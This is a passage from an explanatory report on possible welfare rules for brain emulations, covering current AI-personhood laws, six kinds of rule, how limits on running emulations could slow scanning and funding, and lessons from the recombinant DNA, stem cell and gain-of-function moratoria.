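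More computers would help with short tests, because a team could run many at once. They would help less with a week of learning, because the model cannot start its second day until it has finished the first. Spreading one model over more chips can speed it up, but only until communication between the chips becomes the main delay. If speeds improved only as fast as computer memory has, by about 110-fold in twenty years, closing a 120-fold gap would take slightly more than twenty years. Better software or specialised chips could close it much sooner.

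Hardware may therefore limit long tests before a welfare rule does. Suppose a rule allowed each team 100 simulated hours per year. A computer running continuously at 1/120 of real speed would simulate only 73 hours a year, so the rule would not delay a team with one such computer. If the computer ran in real time, the team would use up its allowance in just over four days.

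## What welfare rules could require, and which steps each would reach

Welfare rules could cap the number of simulated hours allowed each year, or require researchers to get approval, block pain, apply separately for each species, preserve copies or stop altogether. No government appears to have adopted any of these rules. Most would affect only simulations of a whole brain, but a loosely worded ban could also stop brain mapping and model fitting.

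### No law protects emulations yet

EU and UK animal research law and the US Public Health Service's policy protect living animals. An emulated mouse is software, so a laboratory could legally do things to it that would be illegal to do to the mouse it came from.

AI law does not fill the gap. According to The Digital Minds Newsletter, the EU AI Act's voluntary code of practice for developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models includes risks to non-human welfare among those developers should consider. But an emulated mouse would hardly count as a general-purpose model, and developers can consider a risk without acting on it.

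Some US states have moved in the opposite direction. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where lawmakers have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood, consciousness or both. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such laws. According to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, the Tennessee law of April 2026 excludes AI, algorithms, software programs and any type of machine from the definition of "person", so it would apply to brain emulations even if a court decided that they were not AI.

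A state could still protect emulations under these four laws. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, but it treats non-human animals, plants and the weather the same way. The Utah Code (2024) defines personhood as having the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of another legal person. Lawmakers protect animals without this status by placing duties on the people who keep or use them, and they could do the same for emulations. But the Utah law would prevent a court from recognising an emulated human as a person, so it matters much more for emulated humans than for emulated mice.

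Bills that declare AI non-sentient are a bigger obstacle. The Missouri House's *HB 1746* would do this for all purposes of state law. If it passed and emulations counted as AI, a Missouri rule protecting emulations that might be sentient would not cover any of them. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) quotes similar wording from an Ohio bill.

Neither bill has become law. Trau reported in November that Ohio's lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline (*Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026). Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI consciousness by 94 votes to 2 in March, but the state ended up with almost no new AI regulation (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). The newest proposal, from Kentucky, would ensure that AI isn't considered a person and stop people from using AI to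 avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

Many sponsors share this concern about liability, and some also cite religious beliefs. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found that many of the bills share almost identical text and that lawmakers took little advice from experts on consciousness. Few of the lawmakers seem to have considered brain emulation.

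### Six kinds of rule

The table outlines six rules that could apply once a laboratory has a model to run.

| Rule | What triggers it | What researchers must do | Runs that may continue | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical review | A plan for integrated runs | Justify the runs and reduce possible harm | Approved runs | Roughly what the model might feel |
| Blocking pain or suppressing activity | Running a model that has pain pathways | Silence those pathways, or dampen the whole model | Any run with the block in place | Which neurons to silence, and whether the block works |
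| Limits on stimuli and run length | A harmful input, or a run above a time limit | Stay within the limits and keep logs | Short runs with mild inputs | What harms that species |
| Permission by species | The first integrated run of a new species | Submit evidence and wait for a decision | Runs of permitted species, and part-models | Whether the species can suffer |
| Rules on pausing, copying and deletion | Stopping, duplicating, altering or erasing a model | Save its state, record copies and control access | Nearly all, unless consent is required | How to restore a saved state exactly |
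| Moratorium | An aim, a known risk or a type of run named in the ban | Stop the work | Work outside the ban | Which models could be conscious |

### Ethical review

Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. The rule that follows most directly is a review like the one for animal research. EU law already requires scientists to replace animals where they can, use fewer of them and make procedures less harmful. An emulation laboratory could replace some integrated runs with partial models, avoid others by sharing logs, and make the remaining runs shorter or less painful.

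A committee would also have to weigh the benefits. Experiments on an emulated mouse might spare living mice, but Sandberg warns, according to Gizmodo, that making simulations accurate enough for this will probably require more animal testing first.

For a healthy emulated mouse, the committee could use existing standards for mice. Faulty models are harder to assess, because no animal standard covers a brain with a sign error. For these, the committee could look for the signs of consciousness that doctors and vets check for in real brains. Under this approach, as described in an article reposted by MacSurfer, activity resembling an epileptic seizure suggests that the model is probably not conscious, though it is closer to something worrying than activity unlike any brain's. A committee could require a laboratory to monitor its model and stop if the activity entered a range the committee had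 not approved.

It would be more practical for the committee to approve a programme of runs, with limits on what researchers may change, than to approve each version of a model separately. Minnick and colleagues tested at least 20 versions when they corrected the overactive smell pathway in their fly model. If each had needed its own application, most of their work would have been paperwork. EU authorities already authorise animal research by project.

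Chomanski argues that the choice of institution matters as much as the rules. An emulation's operators could withhold anything it needed to live well, so whether creating an emulation is acceptable depends on what stops them from abusing this power. Chomanski favours a competitive system with many centres of authority over a single central one. This could protect emulations from one bad regulator, but laboratories might choose the most lenient reviewer.

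### Blocking pain or suppressing activity

Sandberg told Live Science that researchers might give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave pain systems out of the model. The simplest method would be to hold the output of chosen neurons at zero, which takes little code and which researchers can reverse at any time. Imitating a real painkiller would be riskier in an unfinished model, because an error in the chemical signalling could make the simulated drug increase pain.

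Choosing which neurons to silence is harder. Emulation works by copying, so a team could reproduce a mouse's fear without knowing which neurons cause it. The article reposted by MacSurfer therefore seems too optimistic in suggesting that people who know enough to build a digital brain capable of suffering should also know enough to bypass its pain centres. Mammals also have no single pain centre. Silencing the nerves that signal injury would prevent pain from a simulated wound, but not fear, hunger or the kind of pain that people feel in a missing limb.

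A broader approach comes from Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, which lists four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer:

- it is conscious;
- it has a conscious model of itself;
- it has states that it wants to end;
- it experiences those states as simply real, and so cannot distance itself from them.

If Metzinger is right, blocking any one of these would prevent suffering. A virtual anaesthetic might block the first by dampening activity until the model resembled an unconscious animal. Blocking the third might mean preventing fear and distress as well as pain, though nobody knows how to do this completely. The other two are less useful for emulation. Metzinger hopes engineers could design machines without a human-like sense of self, but an emulated mouse redesigned in this way would no longer be a faithful copy.

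### Whether blocking pain would spoil the tests

An emulation is supposed to respond as the original animal does, so a model with its pain switched off is inaccurate by design. This is a serious problem for tests of pain itself, but many other tests do not depend on pain.

| Test | Needs intact pain processing? | How researchers could limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Predict responses to sights or smells | No | Keep the block on |
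| Find food or keep a heading | Usually not | Keep the block on and compare with animals given painkillers |
| Learn from a reward | No | Keep the block on |
| Learn from a painful punishment | Yes | Test as much as possible with rewards first |
| Pull away from heat | Yes | Test the reflex in a model of the limb and spinal cord |
| Respond correctly to a painkiller | Yes | Use a few short runs with the weakest useful signal |
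| Solve a maze or name ink colours, in a human emulation | No | Keep the block on |

Comparing the model with animals given painkillers would make many tests fairer, because both would lack normal pain. The match would not be exact, since a drug spreads through the body and often causes drowsiness, while a block in the model can be limited to chosen neurons. Researchers would have to rule out this mismatch as the cause of any difference in behaviour.

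Some substitutes would also miss faults. Flies use different dopamine neurons to learn from rewards and from punishments, so a model that learned correctly from sugar could still fail to learn from an electric shock. A reflex in a model of the spinal cord would not show whether the brain later made the mouse avoid the place where it had been hurt. A team that wanted a complete mouse emulation would therefore need some runs with pain intact. It could leave these until the model had passed every other test, so that it would not have to repeat them because of unrelated faults. A team that only wanted to study vision might never need such runs.

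A virtual anaesthetic would rule out almost all tests of behaviour. But scientists often record from anaesthetised animals, and a team could compare those recordings with the model's dampened activity. This would be a useful first check for runaway activity before the team made the model fully active, though it would not show that the model worked correctly when awake.

### Limits on stimuli and run length

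A time limit should count simulated time, because emulations can run slower or faster than real brains. At 1/120 of real speed, an hour of computing contains only 30 seconds of brain activity. In Bradley and Saad's story about the emulation Emma, one stage of testing lasts about 10 million subjective years but takes just under two years of ordinary time. At that rate, an hour of computing would contain more than 500 years of experience. The limit should also add up time across copies, since 60 copies that each run for a minute produce an hour of simulated time.

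Harmful inputs are fairly easy to identify when they simulate physical injuries, because animal researchers already classify procedures by severity. A rule would also have to cover activating a model's pain neurons directly, which a team can do without simulating an injury. Some harmful treatment doesn't involve pain. For example, Emma's developers test whether she keeps her values after social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement.

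Most tests of single pathways and predictions of the next half-minute would fit within a limit of a few simulated minutes, but a test of learning over a week would not. A rule could allow the longer test if the emulation's surroundings were good enough. Sandberg also suggested that virtual environments might be too boring for an emulation, in which case researchers would have to improve them. Boredom would hardly matter in a three-second run but could matter a great deal over a week.

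### Permission species by species

Regulators could grant permission in the order researchers are likely to attempt each species. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* reports that Sandberg predicts pond snails and fruit flies will come before mice. If regulators copied the boundary in the EU's animal research directive, teams could emulate worms, flies and snails without permission but would need it for fish and mice.

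Permission to emulate each new species could depend on what researchers learned from the last one, such as whether their monitoring detected faults in time. But success with a fly would be weak evidence that a pain block would work in a mouse, because the two brains are organised so differently. Much of the evidence for the mouse would have to come from partial models and experiments on living mice.

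The rule would also need a way to classify models that mix species. The "digital sphinx" combined a worm's neural network with a fly's body. If the rule went by the brain that supplied the wiring, the sphinx would count as a worm, which seems sensible because the body could not feel anything by itself. If a model combined data from several species, the regulator could apply the rules for the most protected one.

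Someone would have to keep the list of species up to date. The Regulatory Review cites the UK's standing committee on animal sentience, which advises Parliament as the science develops. A similar committee could advise on emulations without waiting for agreement about consciousness.

### Pausing, copying and deletion

Researchers debugging a model routinely stop it, copy it, change it and go back to an earlier version. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the computer could erase or alter an emulation, or copy it illicitly without being detected. BioEdge asks whether an emulated animal has died if an identical copy survives, and whether repeatedly deleting copies would respect its dignity.

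Regulators could avoid having to answer these questions by adopting a moderate rule that requires researchers to save a model's state before stopping it, keep a register of copies and get approval before deleting the last one. A mouse model's state takes up 1 to 2 terabytes, so a thousand saved states would need only 1 to 2 petabytes. The uncompressed images from the original scan would take up hundreds of times that much space. Pausing a model and later resuming it from exactly the same state would probably not harm it, since nothing happens in the model while it is off.

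Restoring an earlier state is more troubling, because it erases everything the emulation has learned since then. Emma's developers do this to correct her values and keep her productive. A rule could allow it only for repairing faults, but the operation would be the same whatever its purpose, so inspectors would have to rely on the laboratory's records of why it restored the earlier state.

Stronger rules could stop development entirely. Gizmodo's article proposes seven rights for human-like emulations, including rights not to be experimented on and not to have their source code changed against their will. These are reasonable protections for a finished emulation of a person, but if they applied from the first run, they would prohibit most debugging, because an emulation with serious faults might be unable to understand a request for consent. The person whose brain was scanned could consent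 in advance, but the emulation, not that person, would undergo the tests.

Letting an emulation end a test would be a less demanding way to respect its wishes. The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that the AI company Anthropic introduced a "bail button" for distressed behaviour in its models. The equivalent for an emulated mouse could be a door out of the test chamber. The mouse would have to move well enough to use it, so the door would not protect an early model that could barely walk.

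### Metzinger's moratorium and other proposals

Metzinger calls for a global ban until 2050 on research meant to create synthetic phenomenology, or conscious experience in machines, and research that "indirectly and knowingly risks" creating it. There is no good theory of consciousness or suffering, so nobody can calculate the risk of creating artificial suffering on an enormous scale. Metzinger considers it unethical to take such a risk.

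The proposal restricts research as well as running emulations, so it could apply long before a laboratory had a whole-brain model. If a company announced that it was mapping a mouse brain to create a conscious emulation, its scanning would be part of research that directly aimed at consciousness, even though scanning cannot itself produce consciousness. The words "indirectly and knowingly risks" could also cover publishing a connectome, since that might help someone else build and run an emulation.

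The word "knowingly" also creates a loophole. A researcher who sincerely believed that computers can't be conscious could run an emulated mouse without knowingly risking anything. Researchers who had studied the question carefully might therefore face stricter limits than those who had ignored it.

A footnote in Metzinger's paper makes the scope even less certain. It describes synthetic phenomenology as aiming at "modeling, evolving, and designing conscious systems" on artificial hardware. Mice are probably conscious, so read literally, this could include a model of a mouse's visual cortex that nobody expects to feel anything. A narrower reading is more plausible, because the abstract defines the banned research by the risk that artificial consciousness will emerge, and the whole argument concerns preventing suffering. That reading would ban integrated runs of an emulated mouse by anyone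 who thought the model might be conscious, and probably also modelling done specifically to prepare for such runs. Ordinary connectomics and most models of parts of the brain would remain legal. A law with the same wording would still leave laboratories unsure exactly what it banned.

Metzinger intends the first version of the ban to be temporary. It could end before 2050 or continue after it, and more precise limits could replace it as the evidence improves. Metzinger also wants more research on artificial suffering, but acknowledges that this research might be what first creates it. For example, comparing an emulated mouse's activity with and without a pain block might teach researchers a lot about suffering, but they would have to run a mouse that might suffer.

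*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's case in *Artificial Suffering* rests on a category error and is unsound as formulated. The article reposted by MacSurfer reports that Sandberg urges caution but does not want to end emulation experiments entirely. This fits his suggestions of pain relief and good surroundings, which would serve no purpose if nobody could run an emulation.

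The delay that Bradley and Saad propose has no end date, so it could not expire too early, but it could last indefinitely if nobody had the authority to decide that the ethical problems were solved. For laws on AI personhood, The Regulatory Review suggests expiry after ten years unless lawmakers renew them, or a mandatory review if a body such as the US National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. A moratorium on emulation could include both provisions.

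Voluntary standards are another option. They could take effect sooner than a law, but laboratories could ignore them. In 2025, the company Conscium issued an open letter calling for responsible approaches to research that could create conscious machines, according to The Digital Minds Newsletter.

### Deciding which work a rule covers

A welfare rule could apply based on a researcher's aim, the number of neurons in a model or the kind of run. The table applies one example of each type of rule to work a laboratory might do. The first rule covers any work intended to produce a conscious emulation. The second covers running any model with more than a million neurons. The third covers integrated runs of models whose wiring comes mainly from a connectome.

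| Work | Aim | Neuron count | Kind of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping a mouse brain to create a conscious emulation | Yes | No | No |
| Mapping the same brain to study disease | No | No | No |
| Running a human-sized network with estimated wiring, to test a computer | No | Yes | No |
| Running an accurate zebrafish larva emulation, to test drugs | No | No | Yes |
| Sending a brief odour signal through a whole-fly model | No | No | Yes |
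| Running an accurate mouse emulation, to study memory | No | Yes | Yes |

A rule whose scope depended on a project's aim would restrict some work unnecessarily and miss some work it should cover. If two teams planned identical maps of a mouse brain, the rule would stop only the team that mentioned conscious emulation in its grant application. The other team could later run an accurate emulated mouse to study memory without being covered by the rule. Teams would also quickly learn to describe their aims differently.

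Neuron counts are easier to check but have little to do with suffering. The limit of a million neurons would cover the Fudan network, whose wiring was mostly guesswork, but not a perfect emulation of a zebrafish larva, which has fewer than 100,000. A limit of 50,000 would cover the larva, but also many models of small pieces of mouse cortex.

The kind of run is the best of these starting points, because a rule based on it would leave mapping and most fitting alone and apply when a whole emulated brain becomes active. But the example in the table is too simple. Regulators might exempt runs of a few seconds that do not activate pain or fear circuits, such as the odour test. Teams might also try to avoid the rule by leaving out a small part of the brain, so the definition could include any model that combines the circuits for pain or fear with those for internal state and behaviour, whatever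 share of the brain it covers.

Regulators would have to revise such a list of circuits as neuroscience advanced, and some cases would remain uncertain. But a laboratory could usually tell from its model and test plan whether it needed permission, without first deciding whether the model was conscious.

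## How limits on running emulations could slow the other steps

A welfare rule that covered only integrated runs would leave laboratories free to scan brains and trace their wiring, but it could still slow this work indirectly. Researchers use runs to find out what a scan missed, and successful runs help attract money and staff. If the rule allowed runs of worms, flies and fish, researchers would probably lose little information until a team wanted to scan a human brain. The effect on money and staff is harder to predict, though most past restrictions on one part of a field did little lasting damage to related work.

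### How runs guide scanning

Limits on running emulations could slow scanning too, mainly because nobody yet knows everything a scan needs to capture. Zanichelli and colleagues name several details whose importance is poorly understood, including gap junctions, particular proteins, neuromodulators and glia, the non-neuronal cells that support neurons. Running a model and seeing where it fails to match the animal helps researchers identify missing data, which the next scan can collect.

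The choice of microscope also depends on what a scan needs to capture. Electron microscope images show little of a cell's chemistry, so if a model turned out to need data on which receptors each synapse had, a laboratory with a complete set of these images might have to start again with another mouse.

Suppose a fish model includes every detail researchers could measure, and correctly predicts 90% of the fish's responses to new stimuli. The researchers then remove one kind of detail at a time. Without glia, the model still gets 90% right, but without neuropeptides it gets only 60%. Future scans of similar brains should therefore record neuropeptides and can probably ignore glia. If the full model had predicted only 50% correctly, the researchers would have known that something was wrong but not what it was.

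Some examples of this kind of feedback already exist. Andregg acknowledged that Eon could not connect its virtual fly's brain to the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned that fly's body, and said Eon now plans to scan a brain and body together. Minnick and colleagues' fly model is missing an electrical connection in the escape pathway, which is a reason to prefer a scanning method that shows such connections.

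But researchers could have found both problems under a ban on integrated runs. Eon did not need to run a virtual fly to know that the body was missing. Biologists already knew about the electrical connection, and a model of the escape pathway alone would have failed in the same way. Integrated runs will probably become more useful for finding problems once researchers have filled the known gaps.

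### Starting with small animals

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy. Researchers would collect data on activity, wiring and molecules from the same individual worms, flies and zebrafish larvae to work out which details an emulation needs. They would also learn how to predict what a neuron does from its structure. Such predictions would be especially useful for mammals, whose brains researchers can scan but cannot record in full.

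Zanichelli and colleagues want other work on mammals to continue alongside the small-animal work, with researchers making connectomes cheaper and designing computers with more memory. Even a ban on all integrated runs would not stop this work. It would mainly leave researchers less sure what to measure when they were ready to scan a whole mammalian brain.

A rule that permitted emulations of worms, flies and fish would avoid much of that problem. Researchers can compare a small animal's emulation with recordings from a large part of its nervous system, so they have a good chance of tracing an error to its cause. Recordings cover much less of a mouse's brain, so if an emulated mouse behaved strangely, researchers would struggle to tell whether the scan had missed a molecule or they had chosen the wrong parameters.

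The fish runs are the most important of the three. Most worm neurons signal through gradual changes in voltage rather than spikes, and the ancestors of insects and mammals separated more than 500 million years ago. Zebrafish are vertebrates and share many brain regions and neuromodulators with mice. A rule that followed the EU's boundary for animal research would restrict fish runs, and researchers would lose the best substitute for a mammal. Regulators could reduce the loss by approving short fish runs that don't activate pain pathways.

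### What only mammals could show

Mice have a layered cortex, which fish and flies lack, and some of their cell types have no close equivalent in smaller animals. If fish models worked even when they left out a certain protein, that would therefore be only moderate evidence that mouse models could leave it out too. Researchers could get some of the missing evidence from mouse tissue and from models of parts of the mouse brain.

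| Question about a mouse scan | Best evidence without an integrated mouse run | What might remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which molecules set the strength of a synapse? | Images and recordings of the same pieces of mouse tissue | Little, if the samples cover enough cell types |
| Do glia in the cortex matter? | Part-models of the cortex, with and without glia | Effects that depend on the rest of the brain |
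| Which neuromodulators should the scan cover? | Whole-fish runs and experiments on living mice | Whether the chosen set is enough for a whole mouse |
| Does the scan capture long-term memories? | Whole-fly and whole-fish runs, and part-models of the mouse hippocampus | Whether an emulated mouse would remember what the original had learned |

Whether a scan has captured memories is the hardest question to answer without running an emulated mouse. Researchers could train a mouse to find its way through a maze, scan its brain and put the emulation in a simulated copy of the maze. If the emulation took the right route, the scan would have captured the memory. If it moved and learned normally but had forgotten the route, the scan would probably have missed something that stores memories.

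A team could try this first with a fly that had learned to avoid an odour. But mammals store memories differently. The hippocampus helps form many new memories, which come to depend more on the cortex over the following weeks. An emulated fly that remembered an odour would therefore not show that a mouse scan had captured a month-old memory, let alone that a human scan had captured someone's childhood memories.

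### Why a human scan raises the stakes

If a mouse scan misses something, researchers can scan another mouse. Scanning a human brain also destroys it, so a team that wants to copy a particular person can't repeat the scan. A team that wants a general human emulation based on data from many people, which Schons expects to come first, can scan another donor, but a second human map could cost tens of billions of dollars.

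Emulating a mouse before scanning a human brain could therefore be very valuable. As an invented example, suppose the first human scan has a 40% chance of missing something essential, but only a 10% chance if the team has already validated an emulated mouse, and that a second human scan would take ten years and cost $30 billion. Validating the mouse first would then save three years and $9 billion on average. If a ban on mouse runs had one year left, the team would probably wait, but if it had ten years left, a team that only cared about finishing early would scan the human brain without waiting.

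If a rule protected emulated mice but did not restrict human scans, a team could end up discovering its scanning errors in an emulated human instead of a mouse. Regulators could prevent this by prohibiting anyone from running human emulations until a mouse emulation had passed its tests, but they would also have to let someone run the mouse emulation.

A team could also reduce the risk by preserving a donor's brain but waiting to cut it until researchers knew more about what to measure. Preservation would still have to protect the right molecules.

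Another option is to measure more than the model is likely to need. If technicians can label five proteins in each round of staining, covering 20 proteins takes four rounds and about four times as much imaging as a single round. They could also keep the expanded tissue and stain it again if another protein turned out to matter, as long as that protein had survived the preparation. Staining again later is impossible with electron microscopy methods that shave away each layer of the brain after imaging it.

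### Money and people

Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues think the total is probably no more than 5,000 even when people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. In a field this small, they argue, each person who joins or leaves can make a large difference. If a welfare rule led 50 of those working directly on emulation to leave, the field would lose at least a tenth of its core workforce. Modellers whose work depended on integrated runs would be the most likely to leave, while many microscope developers could continue their work unchanged.

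Demonstrations also help recruit people and raise money. Andregg announced the virtual fly as a first step towards uploading people and ended the announcement by inviting readers to help. Zanichelli and colleagues expect validated emulations of small animals to help justify the much larger investments needed for mammals. A ban that included flies and fish could therefore make it harder to fund a mouse or human project, while one that started with mice would still let companies show investors a working fish emulation.

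Connectomics depends much less on emulation, because neuroscientists want brain maps for their own research, which doesn't require running an emulation. For example, The Transmitter reported in October 2026 that Davi Bock, who is involved in the $19 million project to widen access to the technology, plans to build a pipeline for smaller imaging projects that let researchers compare samples, instead of attempting another very large connectome.

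This money would not necessarily pay for the maps that emulation needs, though. Cheaper and faster microscopy helps everyone, but comparing small pieces of tissue is very different from mapping a whole mammalian brain. Neuroscientists have good reasons to want a mouse connectome, and the NIH has already paid for work towards one. A first human connectome, at around $100 billion, would be much harder for neuroscientists to justify, so it probably depends more on funders who want an emulation. A long ban on running emulated humans could discourage those funders years before anyone had a human emulation ready to run.

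### Three earlier restrictions

Scientists have previously had to stop one kind of experiment while related work remained legal. The restrictions in the three cases below lasted for very different lengths of time.

| | Recombinant DNA | Embryonic stem cells | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Two kinds of experiment that joined DNA from different sources | US federal funding for research on newly created human cell lines | New US federal funding for making certain viruses more dangerous |
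| How long | About seven months, from July 1974 to February 1975, with NIH guidelines following in July 1976 | Seven years and seven months, from August 2001 to March 2009 | Three years and two months, from October 2014 to December 2017 |
| Who had to stop | Scientists worldwide, voluntarily | US laboratories, when using federal money | Laboratories with US federal funding |

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

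Recombinant DNA technology joins genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, 11 scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking colleagues to defer two kinds of experiment until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards. They set no end date. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind would create self-copying loops of DNA that carried genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins. The other would combine self-copying DNA with DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses.

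*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists disliked it. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the research should resume under strict guidelines. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the NIH issued guidelines in July 1976 that matched the precautions to the type of experiment. The strictest level required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out.

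The political dispute lasted much longer than the moratorium. Fredrickson (1991), who directed the NIH when it wrote the guidelines, describes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* about five years of angry hearings, proposed laws and attempts to stop the research in court. Congress never passed a restrictive law, and Berg and Singer credit this partly to the scientists' willingness to act early.

Meanwhile, related work continued. Yi (2025) notes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Stanford filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium. Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Laboratories were soon racing to clone the insulin gene, and one at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new rules. The National Library of Medicine concludes that the moratorium slowed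 progress only briefly and that standard rules later helped the work advance.

Yi also describes how safety worries affected Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory. In 1971, before the moratorium, she gave up a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into gut bacteria. She later moved to England to work on other research tools, partly because of her concerns about genetic engineering. Another of Berg's students, John Morrow, carried out an important cloning experiment with outside collaborators in 1973. The field lost a talented researcher but still made rapid progress, whereas emulation has far fewer people who could fill such a gap.

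This case is only moderately reassuring. Scientists could test whether the modified bacteria were dangerous, and the risks turned out to be small. By 1995, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated. Scientists have no comparable way to test whether an emulated mouse suffers, so regulators might relax a welfare rule much more slowly.

### Embryonic stem cells, 2001–09

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but researchers obtained them by destroying embryos. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing lines of these cells, but not for creating or studying new ones. Scientists could still use private or state money for the new lines.

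Using other money was a burden in practice. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* reports that researchers had to raise private funds and set up separate laboratories with their own staff and equipment. Fred Gage, who studied how the cells become brain cells at the Salk Institute in San Diego, was limiting his work in the area because it took so much time and money from other projects.

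Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect on the field. They started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells published before the policy, and counted how often later papers cited them each year. For comparison, they used 51 papers on RNA interference, a new area of genetics that the policy did not affect. If R is the number of citations from US papers divided by the number from foreign papers, the basic comparison is:

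effect = (R after ÷ R before, for stem cells) ÷ (R after ÷ R before, for RNA interference)

A result of 1 would mean the policy had no effect, and 0.6 would mean US research was 40% below the expected level. The full statistical model also accounted for each paper's age and usual citation rate.

Furman and colleagues found that US output was 35–40% below the expected level overall. The shortfall was 59% in 2002–03 and 29% in 2004–07, though in 2007 alone it was no longer statistically detectable. Leading universities recovered better than others, probably because they could raise private money more easily. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers written with foreign partners fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards.

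Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of US research. They counted 1,847 papers published by 2010 and found that US scientists contributed 34%, the same share as in RNA interference. Their conclusion conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because only 42 papers appeared in the field's first five years, so even a large early shortfall would hardly change the total.

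Vakili and colleagues cite an estimate that US research on creating new cell lines, which the policy targeted, fell by about 6% relative to other US research on embryonic stem cells. They think state funding and foreign partners made up for much of the lost federal support. But state money cannot explain the start of the recovery, which Furman and colleagues date to 2004, because no state paid for research projects until December 2005.

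The restrictions seem to have had little effect on neighbouring research. In the data from Furman and colleagues, the US share of research on other stem cells fell modestly from 2003, which might be a side effect of the policy. An international comparison by Vakili and colleagues gives stronger evidence. The ten countries it identified as having tighter limits, typically a legal ban on research on human embryonic stem cells, produced only 11% of the world's papers on those cells, but 28% of papers on other stem cells and 25% of those on RNA interference. Some of the difference may reflect cultural attitudes rather than the law. Still, the comparison suggests that even strict limits on one kind of research can leave nearby fields largely intact when those fields have their own purposes and funders, as connectomics does.

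The comparison is weaker in other ways. New cell lines were a starting material for further research, whereas an integrated run comes near the end of an emulation project. A national welfare rule would also be easier to avoid, because an emulation team could send its model to a computer in another country, while stem cell researchers who wanted to work abroad needed a partner with a suitable laboratory. On the other hand, a large university can survive several years of low funding better than a small start-up can. If a welfare rule caused a shortfall like that of 2002–03, some emulation companies might close before funding recovered.

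### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better able to spread through the air between mammals. It also halted such experiments under existing contracts and asked grant holders to pause theirs voluntarily.

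The 2014 US pause on funding for gain-of-function research was narrow in scope. According to the US health department's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), it did not apply to computer models, or to experiments with isolated viral genes that did not produce a virus able to infect cells and copy itself. Disease surveillance could generally continue too. A welfare rule that restricts whole-brain runs but allows models of parts of the brain would be similarly narrow.

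During the pause on gain-of-function research, Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison used a system without live virus to identify mutations that help a bird flu enzyme work in mammals, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. When the pause ended, Kawaoka planned to propose testing how those mutations affected the virus's ability to copy itself. An emulation team could similarly improve its maps and its models of individual parts during a ban, then test them together afterwards. But it could spend years building on an error that running the parts together would have revealed.

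Some researchers fared worse. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, told CIDRAP about colleagues whose work was in limbo and the time scientists had spent justifying their research. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause initially stopped 21 projects, 10 of which later received funding through exemptions. *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies* reports that officials still had not decided what would happen to a handful of the studies when the pause ended.

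These accounts do not measure how much the pause slowed virology. The affected projects were also a tiny part of a large field, whereas a ban on integrated runs could stop a large share of the teams that model whole brains. Exemptions would help only if they came quickly enough for a small team to keep its staff.

The length of the pause is a clearer warning, because the government expected its review to take 12 months but lifted the pause only after 38. A temporary ban on emulated mice could overrun by even more if regulators waited for agreement about whether the mice could suffer. They could avoid an indefinite wait by setting an expiry date, or by allowing limited runs under interim rules like those the scientists at Asilomar adopted.

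## How long the delay would be

If a welfare rule added time to the final tests of a human emulation, it would probably delay completion by the same amount, because the computer, scan and fitted model would all be ready by then. Time added to earlier work would often matter less, because another step might be holding up the project anyway. In the examples below, which use invented dates, the delay ranges from nothing if approval is obtained in advance to more than 33 years if each of 200 rounds of testing needs its own approval.

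### Sandberg's arrival model

The basic calculation comes from the 2014 model by Sandberg, in which the first human emulation arrives at T, the latest of three other dates:

T = max(H, S, N)

H is the date when a project can afford a large enough computer, S is the date when someone can scan a human brain in enough detail, and N is the date when neuroscientists can turn the scan into a working model. Emulation becomes possible only at the latest of the three dates, so reaching the other two sooner does not bring it forward.

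Nobody knows these dates, so Sandberg generated 100,000 random scenarios. Each scenario had a level of biological detail, which determined how much computing the emulation needed, and a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion. H was the year when that budget would buy enough computing, if past price trends continued and eventually levelled off. Serious work on scanning began at a random time within 30 years and typically took about ten more. Sandberg gave the neuroscience a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because progress on such an open-ended problem is probably impossible to predict.

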